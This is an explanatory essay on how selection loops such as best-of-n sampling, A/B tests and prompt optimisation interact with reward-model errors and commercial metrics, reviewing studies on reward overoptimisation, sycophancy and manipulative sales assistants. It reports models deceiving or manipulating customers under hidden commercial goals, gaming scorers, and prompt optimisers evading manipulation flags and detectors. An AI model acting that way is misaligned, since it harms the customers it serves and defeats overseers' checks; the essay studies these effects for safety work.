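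*The Price equation program* (2018) describes a rule that biologists have used for decades: natural selection raises the average of a trait in proportion to its covariance with fitness. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher fitness. Starting in 1959, for example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

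*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tested the rule on a small language model during reinforcement learning. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, agreeing with the user went along with being correct, and the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, it ended up ignoring them. The covariances, added up over 100 updates, came within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change.

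That experiment changed the model's weights, and the covariances came from comparing the model before and after each update, so they explained the change but did not forecast it. A deployer that only selects leaves the model unchanged, so it can measure the covariance before starting the loop and use it to forecast the effect.

Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they then ran best-of-n sampling with an ordinary model, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others. The reward models predict how people rate answers, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for a metric like sales, but the same method would apply.

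Average scores can mislead when selection is strong. Suppose that 5% of drafts flatter, and that one in five of these outscores every honest draft while the other four score below every honest draft. Flattering drafts then rank badly on average, and best-of-2 sampling cuts their share of the output from 5% to about 2%. But the share rises above 5% with six or more drafts and reaches 15% with sixteen, because a larger sample is more likely to include a flattering draft that outscores every honest one. A deployer that tests with two drafts and launches with sixteen would wrongly expect selection to reduce flattery.

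The same calculation works for any second measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate, from the model's ordinary outputs alone, how much one reward will change when a system optimises another. If the shop had people check a few hundred drafts for accuracy, it could estimate how accuracy would change at each strength of gentle selection. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong selection, when a handful of drafts carries most of the weight. Whether true value rises or falls also depends on this kind of covariance.

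### Loops without the limit

The limit of n depends on the candidates being independent draws from the same model with the same prompt. An A/B test instead chooses between two versions of the assistant, and it doesn't limit how much they can differ. If the shop's current assistant oversells tents in 1% of replies and a new version does so in 40%, a single decision to ship the new version makes overselling 40 times as common. A failure that occurred in one in a million replies from the old version could occur in one in a hundred from the new one, and a test that tracks only sales might not detect it.

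A bandit has the same problem if its options come from different writers, models or prompts. It can send nearly all traffic to one option, whatever that option contains. Even when the options are sixteen drafts from one model, reusing the winner changes how the harm is spread. Suppose that 1% of drafts are misleading and the metric always prefers them. If the shop selects a reply from sixteen new drafts for each of a million customers, about 150,000 get a misleading one. If it selects one email from sixteen drafts and sends it to all of them, there is a 15% chance that everybody gets a misleading email and an 85% chance that nobody does. The expected number is the same, but the bad case is much worse. However, a list of candidate emails is short enough for people to review before any are sent, as they did in Meta's test, while a million chat replies are too many.

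Prompt optimisation changes the distribution from which the model draws its answers. Wahi compares it with selection and with training, and finds that capping a prompt's length or the number of edits does not usefully limit divergence, because one line can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition may change almost nothing. In one production system Wahi describes, a single prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system got no better at finding defects.

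Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured how prompt optimisation can affect safety. They ran an optimiser for 50 rounds on harmful requests, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with GPT-4.1 both answering the requests and rewriting the prompt. With a helpfulness score as the metric, the share of harmful replies started at 7% and then stayed at or below 5%, because the optimiser added safety instructions to the prompt after the first batch. With two other metrics that measured helpfulness or correctness more narrowly, the share rose from 8% to peaks of 24% and 27%.

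These are the worst prompts from each run, and a deployer might have stopped earlier or later. A threefold increase is also less than best-of-16 sampling could produce in principle. But the researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so sixteen drafts under one prompt would have been identical. Best-of-n sampling would therefore have changed nothing, and the whole increase came from the prompt.

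Best-of-n selection makes a risky answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draft, but training can raise the single-draft probability. *Compute Aligned Training* proposes training models specifically for best-of-n use, so that only the best of n attempts counts and failures are not penalized. This encourages the model to try unusual answers that might score very highly, which makes sense for mathematics problems, where software can check the result. For a shop assistant, however, the n-times limit offers less reassurance if training has already made risky drafts more common.

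### Counting the information in each choice

Loops can also be compared by how much information each decision carries. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log2 k bits. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) supports this measure by showing that the information a choice carries about measurement noise limits how large the winner's curse can be.

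| Loop | Most information per decision | How far answers can shift | Who gets the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-16 sampling | 4 bits | No answer becomes more than 16 times as likely | One user |
| A/B test of two versions | 1 bit | As far as the versions differ | All users |
| Bandit with 50 emails | 5.6 bits | As far as the emails differ | Most later recipients |
| Prompt optimiser choosing among k prompts | log2 k bits a round | No useful limit | Everyone whose request uses the prompt |

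An A/B test can still make a large difference to what users receive, even though it is the weakest loop by this count, because bits measure how finely a loop chooses and not how different the options are. In the shop's A/B test, a single bit was the difference between overselling 1% of the time and 40% of the time.

The count also leaves out what people and software learn while writing the candidates. An optimiser that reads transcripts and error messages gets far more than log2 k bits from a round, and so does an engineer who looks at last month's retention figures before drafting a new prompt. Much of the pressure in these loops probably comes from this learning, before any test begins.

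Slingshot AI ran eight selection cycles on Ash, each with at most four prompts to choose from, so the choices carried at most 2 bits per cycle, or 16 in total. The tent shop's scorer reaches 16 bits in four replies, but each of its choices affects only one reply, and the next question starts again from the same model. On Ash, a winning prompt shaped every conversation until another prompt replaced it.

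Large companies make many more of these decisions. In *Test, launch and optimize your AI products*, Statsig, which sells testing software, offers to link changes in a model or prompt to a customer's growth metrics. The page quotes OpenAI's head of data engineering on running "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users". OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). If 300 experiments each settled whether to ship one change, they would carry up to 300 bits of information from users' behaviour into the product. Some of those bits presumably affected menus and sign-up pages, and OpenAI hasn't said how many affected the model's answers.

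## When a higher score stops meaning a better output

Selection helps users only if higher-scoring answers are also better. Every scorer makes errors, and selection favours the drafts the scorer overrates, an effect known as the winner's curse. Whether this only reduces the benefit or makes answers worse depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose a draft's true value is the roll of a red die, and the scorer's error is the roll of a blue die minus 3.5, so errors average zero. The score is the true value plus the error. A single draft's score and true value both average 3.5. If the software rolls both dice for 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner's score averages 7.6 but its true value averages only 5.5. The two dice count equally toward the score, so on average half of the winner's lead over a single draft is error.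 A deployer that looked only at scores would think selection had added about four points of value, when it had added about two.

The customer is still two points better off. With errors like these, the winner's curse makes the deployer overestimate the benefit of selection, but it doesn't make answers worse. The same thing happens in A/B tests. If a company tests twenty equally good versions of a chatbot, one will have the best retention by luck, and the company will be disappointed when it ships that version.

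Suppose that one draft in a thousand gets a huge error instead, drawn at random between a thousand and a million. Such a draft wins whenever the sample contains one, but its true value is no better than average.

| Drafts | Winner's score, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, with rare huge errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
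| 100 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The huge errors make almost no difference with 16 drafts, but with 10,000 they eliminate the whole benefit, because the software is in effect choosing the draft with the biggest error.

The last column imitates a heavy-tailed error, one where the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has light tails. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the true value of the highest-scoring draft exceeds that of an ordinary draft by an average of 1.09 with 10 drafts, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in drafts adds less true value than the one before, but never reduces it. When errors vary more, true value accounts for a smaller share of the rise in score, only a fifth if the errors have a standard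 deviation of 2.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. Optimising the score can raise true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but if errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach any score while its average true value stays about where it started. The main proofs concern training with a penalty on KL divergence. Under some extra conditions, the same holds for keeping only outputs that score above a high threshold, which is closer to what a selection loop does.

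### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen scores and quality diverge before 2022, but they hadn't measured the divergence carefully because that takes a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

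The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b × d),

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since the divergence is d squared, the gain reaches zero at four times the divergence of the peak. Suppose a proxy's curve peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 drafts. By the formula, 4 drafts give 81% of the largest possible gain, and 64 drafts give 93%. Answers would become worse than unselected ones only after about 8,100 drafts. A deployer whose metric behaved like this would not need to choose n carefully.

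Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score.

Larger proxies and more training data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger answering model didn't help in the same way. The 6-billion-parameter model gave better answers to begin with than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes, but it is some evidence against the model view, since the better model didn't correct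 the scorer's errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later showed that the initial rise with the square root of the divergence isn't a general law. The largest possible gain depends on how scores are distributed, and it follows the square root exactly when they are normal.

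Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest gain in true value grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence. Once K is larger than log M, the data can't support any more selection, and pushing further risks making answers worse. For best-of-n sampling, K grows with the logarithm of n, so twice as many comparisons support at most about twice as many drafts.

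The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 8,192 answers per question, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the gold model's labels contained no noise, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Using log M without the square root worked nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain. But extra data clearly raises the peak very slowly. If every comparison is relevant to the question being answered, the theory implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%.

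### When true value falls

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as a decline in average true reward once selection passes a certain strength, while the score and the divergence from the original model keep rising. In best-of-n sampling, that threshold is a number of drafts. A loop that raises the score but leaves true reward flat wastes money, but it isn't reward hacking by this definition.

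The four patterns mentioned earlier come from their main theorem, which shows that true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger. They assume that true reward is bounded and that no two answers have the same score. They also assume that stronger selection always shifts probability from lower-ranked answers to higher-ranked ones, in a precise sense that best-of-n sampling satisfies.

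As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that, when drafts are ranked by the metric, the bottom half are useless, the next 45% are good, the next 4.9% are useless, and the top 0.1% are good. A user who takes the highest-scoring draft then gets a good answer 45% of the time with one draft, 76% with 4, 10% with 64 and 63% with 1,000. True value rises, falls and rises again, so it changes direction twice, even though the example meets every condition of the theorem. The proof applies a classical result about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of selection.

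The conclusion does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the metric's score rises. This is plausible for many metrics, but a deployer can't assume it. Under this condition, the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues describe are the only possible ones. How the curve starts depends on whether higher-scoring drafts are better on the whole, and how it ends depends on the highest-scoring drafts.

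| Pattern | Across all drafts, a higher score tends to mean | Among the very top drafts, a higher score means | How it could happen in the tent shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady improvement | A better reply | A better reply | The metric subtracts returned tents, so accurate advice scores well |
| Reward hacking | A better reply | A worse reply | Detailed replies sell more tents, but the most detailed ones invent facts |
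| "Reward grokking" (decline, then improvement) | A worse reply | A better reply | Overselling beats a plain warning, but recommending a more suitable tent sells best of all |
| Immediate decline | A worse reply | A worse reply | The more a reply oversells, the more tents it sells |

A small region of bad scores can be enough to cause reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy match the true reward everywhere except in the top 5%, where they reversed the relationship. When choosing among about 50 or more answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the answer with the highest proxy score.

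Selecting from thousands of answers can still improve accuracy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, answer school mathematics problems and used four reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers. Compared with a single unselected answer, accuracy fell by 5.6% with the smallest reward model and rose by 13.1% with the largest. The three larger reward models also raised accuracy on the two other tests. The answering model and the number of answers were the same each time, so the difference came from the reward model.

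### Average value and win rate

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation for why more drafts can hurt. Selection works only if the model writes good answers often enough, which they call coverage. If a model gives a correct answer in 5% of drafts, an ideal system that always gave one of those correct answers would make each 20 times as likely, so the coverage coefficient, C, is 20. A higher C means good answers are harder to find.

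If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n sampling falls short of the ideal system by at most about

C/n + √n × ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is the typical size of the reward model's errors on ordinary drafts (the square root of the average squared error). C/n shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. √n × ε grows because of the winner's curse.

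The square root arises because a small average error can include a few large ones. With an ε of 0.01, the reward model might overrate 1% of drafts by 0.1 or one draft in 10,000 by 1, since both give the same average squared error. If the overrated drafts score just above the good ones, best-of-100 sampling picks an overrated draft about 63% of the time in the first case, and loses about 0.06 in true reward on average. Best-of-10,000 sampling picks one equally often in the second case, but loses about 0.63. The possible loss therefore grows tenfold when the number of drafts grows a hundredfold.

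Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this order occur for some models and reward models. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n sampling can fall short by order ε^(2/3), whereas a more cautious selection method they designed reduces the shortfall to order ε. When ε is 0.01, the shortfalls are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, again leaving out constants.

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, also co-wrote with Sriraman the defence of best-of-n sampling described earlier. They judge the method by win rate and find it optimal when n is chosen well.

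The two results are compatible. The bad cases for average reward involve rare answers whose true value differs greatly from their score. These answers can change the average a lot, but they affect very few comparisons. Suppose selection makes 999 replies in 1,000 slightly more useful, and the remaining one tells a customer to run a stove inside a closed tent. The win rate is 99.9%. If each improvement adds 1 point and the stove advice loses 10,000, the average reply is about 9 points worse.

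The disagreement disappears when answers are either right or wrong, because average reward and win rate then amount to the same thing. Huang and colleagues had already found that best-of-n sampling can be near-optimal in that case. When answers are scored by degree, a deployer could reasonably use win rate to judge everyday quality and a separate measure for severe failures.

### Averaging several reward models

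If selection exploits one reward model's mistakes, a natural response is to train several and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse this approach for the exponential weighting described earlier, where β sets the strength of selection. An answer that the reward model overrates by one point has its weight multiplied by an extra e^β. That factor is about 1.6 when β is 0.5 and about 150 when β is 5, so the same mistake has a much larger effect under strong selection.

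If the errors of different reward models average out to zero for every answer, averaging m of them provably brings the result closer to what a perfect reward model would give. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so using four times as many reward models roughly halves it. This condition fails if all the models score confident answers too high, because their average will then be too high as well.

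Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases for future work. Gao and colleagues had already warned that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy results also suggest a shared bias, since reward models that learn from people's ratings can inherit their raters' preference for agreement. An ensemble therefore works well against noise from limited data but poorly against a mistake in what the data measures.

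### Metrics that never measured honesty

The researchers in these studies judged answers by the same standard that they had trained the reward models to approximate. OpenAI notes that even human preferences can fail to measure what people care about, but sets that problem aside to study the mathematics. Gao and colleagues likewise say that their experiment doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels people give and what those people intend.

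When a shop selects the drafts it expects to sell the most, its reward model may predict sales badly, and sales may also be a poor measure of whether the customer got honest advice. More data helps with the first problem but not the second, because selling a tent and giving good advice are different goals even when the shop generates only one draft.

In the dice example, let the red die now be how useful a reply is, and the blue die how much it oversells the tent. Suppose that both increase sales equally and that the shop's reward model predicts sales perfectly, so the score is the sum of the dice. With 16 drafts, average usefulness and average overselling both rise from 3.5 to 5.5. These are the same numbers as before, but the blue die is no longer an error, because the shop gets exactly the sales that its reward model predicted.

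Whether customers benefit depends on how much overselling hurts them. If a point of overselling does half as much harm as a point of usefulness does good, they end up about one point better off. If the harm and good are equal, selection makes no difference to them. If overselling does twice as much harm, true value is the red die minus twice the blue one, and it falls from −3.5 to −5.5. The decline begins with the second draft, so the best number of drafts is one.

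When the metric measures the wrong thing, a more accurate reward model can make the outputs worse. Random errors in predicting sales weaken selection for everything that increases sales, including overselling. If a shop reduces those errors by collecting more data or averaging several predictors, it also selects more strongly for overselling.

True value rose at first in Gao and colleagues' experiment because they had trained the proxies to imitate the gold model. It may not rise at first under a commercial metric such as sales. That depends on the covariance between predicted sales and true value, which the shop could estimate in advance from a sample of ordinary drafts.

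Either honest or misleading replies could score higher, depending partly on whether the metric counts costs such as returned tents. Mathematics alone can't determine which replies bring in more money, because that depends on how customers respond to being misled and how soon they find out.

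## Experiments on whether commercial metrics reward deception

Researchers have used three main methods to test whether commercial success conflicts with honesty. They train a model on the messages that win over an audience, instruct a model to pursue a commercial goal, or leave the model unchanged and select among its replies. Only the third method isolates what the tent shop's scorer does. Most of the evidence comes from training and instructions, so it may not apply to selection.

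### Training on winning messages

El and Zou built three simulated markets and trained models on the winning messages. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon in the first market, campaign statements for congressional candidates in the second, and social media posts about news articles in the third. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay true to the source.

The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all of these people from short biographies, some of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict what each person had thought of the two messages. The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B,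 with 1,024 items per market for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The trained models mostly beat their untrained versions. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time and Qwen's social media posts won up to 57.5%, though Qwen's sales pitches barely improved. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reactions |
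| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
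| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Some of the large relative increases reflect small absolute changes. A 57.1% rise in misrepresentation means that Qwen wrote about 15 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of about 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. El and Zou report how much the results varied when they repeated the check three times, but that doesn't account for random variation in the pitches the model wrote. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

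Harm and success also didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by up to 28.9%. Qwen's sales pitches may have become more misleading, but they gained almost no sales from it.

The abstract overstates how closely sales and deception rise together, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a model trained by a different method. The Llama trained only on winners increased sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%. The Llama that also learned from reactions increased sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

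For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism. That Llama model produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, while the Qwen model gained only 2.4% in votes. The social media figures all come from the same Qwen model. When gains and harms are compared within the same model, harm still rises in both sales and elections.

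The term "sales" also overstates what El and Zou measured. Each simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so a gain of 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of these contests, not that a shop using the model would sell 6.3% more.

The checks for harm were fairly crude too. For disinformation, the GPT-4o check flagged only numbers that weren't in the source. It could catch a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would miss a false claim without a number and would count a true figure from elsewhere as disinformation. The check for misrepresentation was broader, and covered errors such as a made-up "soft and flexible silicone material" in a pitch for a watch case.

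El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins on average, but some of the harm disappeared. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. So whether a harmful message wins seems to depend a lot on who judges it.

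Thirty-eight human participants also compared sales pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Simulated customers had preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9%, so the simulation predicted people's taste well. However, this doesn't show that people prefer deception. The trained model misrepresented about 2.6% of products, so probably only one or two of the 49 pitches were misleading. Most of the preference must have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

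Selection alone can't explain all of the harm, because choosing the better of two drafts can at most double how often a behaviour appears, and disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. El and Zou compared models before and after training, but comparing the untrained model's winning and losing drafts would have shown more directly whether the simulated audience favoured misleading ones.

Other training experiments had mixed results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. In two families, training on people's preferences made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer to agree with the user. In the third, OLMo 3, it made this 3.3 percentage points more common. On another measure, OLMo 3's sycophancy rose most, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Sycophancy can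 therefore increase a lot under a metric that doesn't measure approval.

### Instructing a model to pursue a commercial goal

An instruction can tell an assistant to do what a metric rewards, such as sell a certain product. Models can refuse such an instruction, but they have no chance to refuse selection because they aren't told it is happening. Resistance to commercial instructions is therefore only indirect evidence about selection loops.

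Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first gave each model no commercial goal, asked it to choose between two options, and kept the situations where it had a clear preference. They then told it to get the customer to take the other option. In one case, an airline passenger who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a commercial goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the passenger's tight finances as a reason.

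Fourteen of the 15 models followed the commercial goal, but to very different degrees. The nine open models promoted the worse option in 54.1% of replies on average, up from 13.9% without the goal. Google's Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. The rate was lower in newer OpenAI models, falling from 66.9% for GPT-4.1-mini to 31.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and at most 2.1% for GPT-6.1-sol.

Many of the models also exploited customers' problems. In the open models, the goal made replies exploit money worries 10.4 percentage points more often than they exploited a customer's statement that money was no problem. For emotional distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The newest Gemini model had larger differences, 21.6 and 19.4 points, so newer models aren't always safer. The difference for money worries was reversed in GPT-5.4-mini, which in one reply advised a customer who was short of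 money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

When given no goal, the open models still promoted the option they usually advised against in 13.9% of replies. If a sales metric always gave those replies the top score, best-of-16 sampling could, by a rough estimate, deliver them up to 91% of the time. For GPT-6.1-sol, the same calculation gives at most 29%. The real figures would probably be lower, because such replies are likely to cluster in certain situations, and selection can't pick them where the model never writes them. But even a model that almost always refuses a commercial instruction may write enough such replies for a selection loop to use.

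Customers may not notice deception. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o gave advice with a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. A deployer that relied on these ratings would have missed the harm.

Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that read the customer's message and the assistant's reply, and it correctly distinguished exploitative sales talk from other sales talk 83% of the time. But when the company told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on undisguised sales talk did little better than chance at telling whether closed models such as Gemini were following a commercial goal. A selection loop would be even harder to trace from the conversation, because even the system prompt would contain no such instruction.

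*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, in which GPT-4o played the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics, and judged how well the user had kept an independent opinion. One experiment added instructions to steer the user to an option, prolong the chat or make the user more dependent. The last two are close to what a company might get from optimising engagement.

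The instructions changed how DeepSeek-V3.2 manipulated users. Its scores rose by 0.70 points for encouraging dependence and 0.36 points for emotional blackmail, and users resisted less. But its score for fabrication fell by 0.47 points, and it faked authority less often. A deployer that checked only for false claims would have seen an improvement, even though the model was putting more emotional pressure on users.

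GPT-5.4's manipulation scores changed only a little under the same pressure, and users resisted about as well as before. This is some evidence that good training can stop a commercial instruction from harming users. That evidence depends on GPT-4o reacting to manipulation as a person would and detecting it when it happens.

Capability alone doesn't seem to provide this resistance. In the main test of 13 models, four of the five that ranked highest on a public leaderboard of general ability also had the highest manipulation scores, with GPT-5.4 the exception. Together with Jiang and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that how a company trains its model matters more than the model's capability.

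Google DeepMind ran a similar test of its own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 real people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, they told it to use manipulative tactics like appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

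In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between them, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. If the same holds among drafts of a single reply, selecting for changed opinions on policy wouldn't favour manipulative drafts much.

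Manipulation seemed more effective in other areas. When the model was instructed to manipulate people, they more often strengthened an existing view if the topic was investment, and more often switched to the other product if it was health supplements. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that finds honest replies work best in one product or country can't assume they will work best elsewhere.

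### Optimising prompts under a penalty for manipulation

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) studied a metric that partly rewards honesty. Online shops increasingly use language models to rank products for customers, so sellers have a reason to write descriptions that those models will rank higher. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 rewrote the descriptions, and the metric was how far a product rose in a list of ten. An optimiser repeatedly changed the rewriting prompt based on the rankings, so the experiment tests prompt optimisation and not selection alone.

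The optimiser started from 15 different prompts, which asked for styles such as technical language or a creative story. Advertising language initially pushed products down by one to two places on average. After optimisation, it slightly helped products with most of the ranking models and did little harm with the rest. Nearly all the prompts ended up asking for accurate, well-organised descriptions that matched what buyers were likely to ask for. Three volunteers rated 100 descriptions from one of these prompts for faithfulness to the original and gave them an average of 91.1 out of 100.

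Bagga and colleagues then tried to make the optimiser cheat by starting it from three manipulative prompts and an ordinary one, and telling it to find rewrites that ranked well without being flagged. The ranking models had instructions to flag manipulative descriptions and rank them lower. Over six rounds, the share of descriptions they flagged fell by 60 percentage points, and products ranked 2.2 places higher on average than with the starting prompts. For the prompt that asked for superlatives and guarantees, the flagged share fell from 100% to less than 8%.

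The manipulative prompts had changed to require a neutral tone and no exaggeration, which suggests that the descriptions became more honest. The drop in flags alone would not have shown this, since optimising to avoid flags could also have produced better-hidden manipulation. Optimisation can therefore improve honesty when the metric penalises manipulation and the judges can recognise it, but metrics such as sales and clicks rarely include such a penalty.

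### Selecting replies without training

The simplest test of the tent shop's loop is to select a model's highest-scoring replies and measure whether they are less honest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this test. The researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, to choose the best of up to 32 replies.

The effects were mixed. Selection made replies less likely to change an answer to agree with the user or to repeat the user's mistakes. When the same reward model guided reinforcement learning, replies became more likely to repeat mistakes and to give feedback that flattered the user. The two procedures may have started from different models, so this isn't a clean comparison. But it shows that the same metric can reduce a kind of sycophancy when used for selection and still fail to prevent it when used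 for training. Shapira and colleagues' later results with public reward models were also mixed.

The largest experiment of this kind used persuasion as the metric. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of British adults discuss political issues with language models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the software sampled 12 or 20 replies from the language model and sent the one with the highest score. All the models had instructions to persuade, so comparing conversations with and without this selection isolates its effect.

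Selection worked best on two Llama models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation. Without selection, these models moved people's opinions by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Selection added 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This is direct evidence that selecting for a commercially useful result can make a model's output less accurate, although the effect was small.

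The gain from selection was much smaller for unmodified commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference. That supports the model view, at least for the number of drafts they tried.

Instructions and training made a bigger difference to accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had trained the two versions differently.

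But training on successful messages didn't always reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The models became no more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. One possible reason is that some of those conversations came from stronger models. So El and Zou's results don't establish that copying successful messages generally makes a model less honest.

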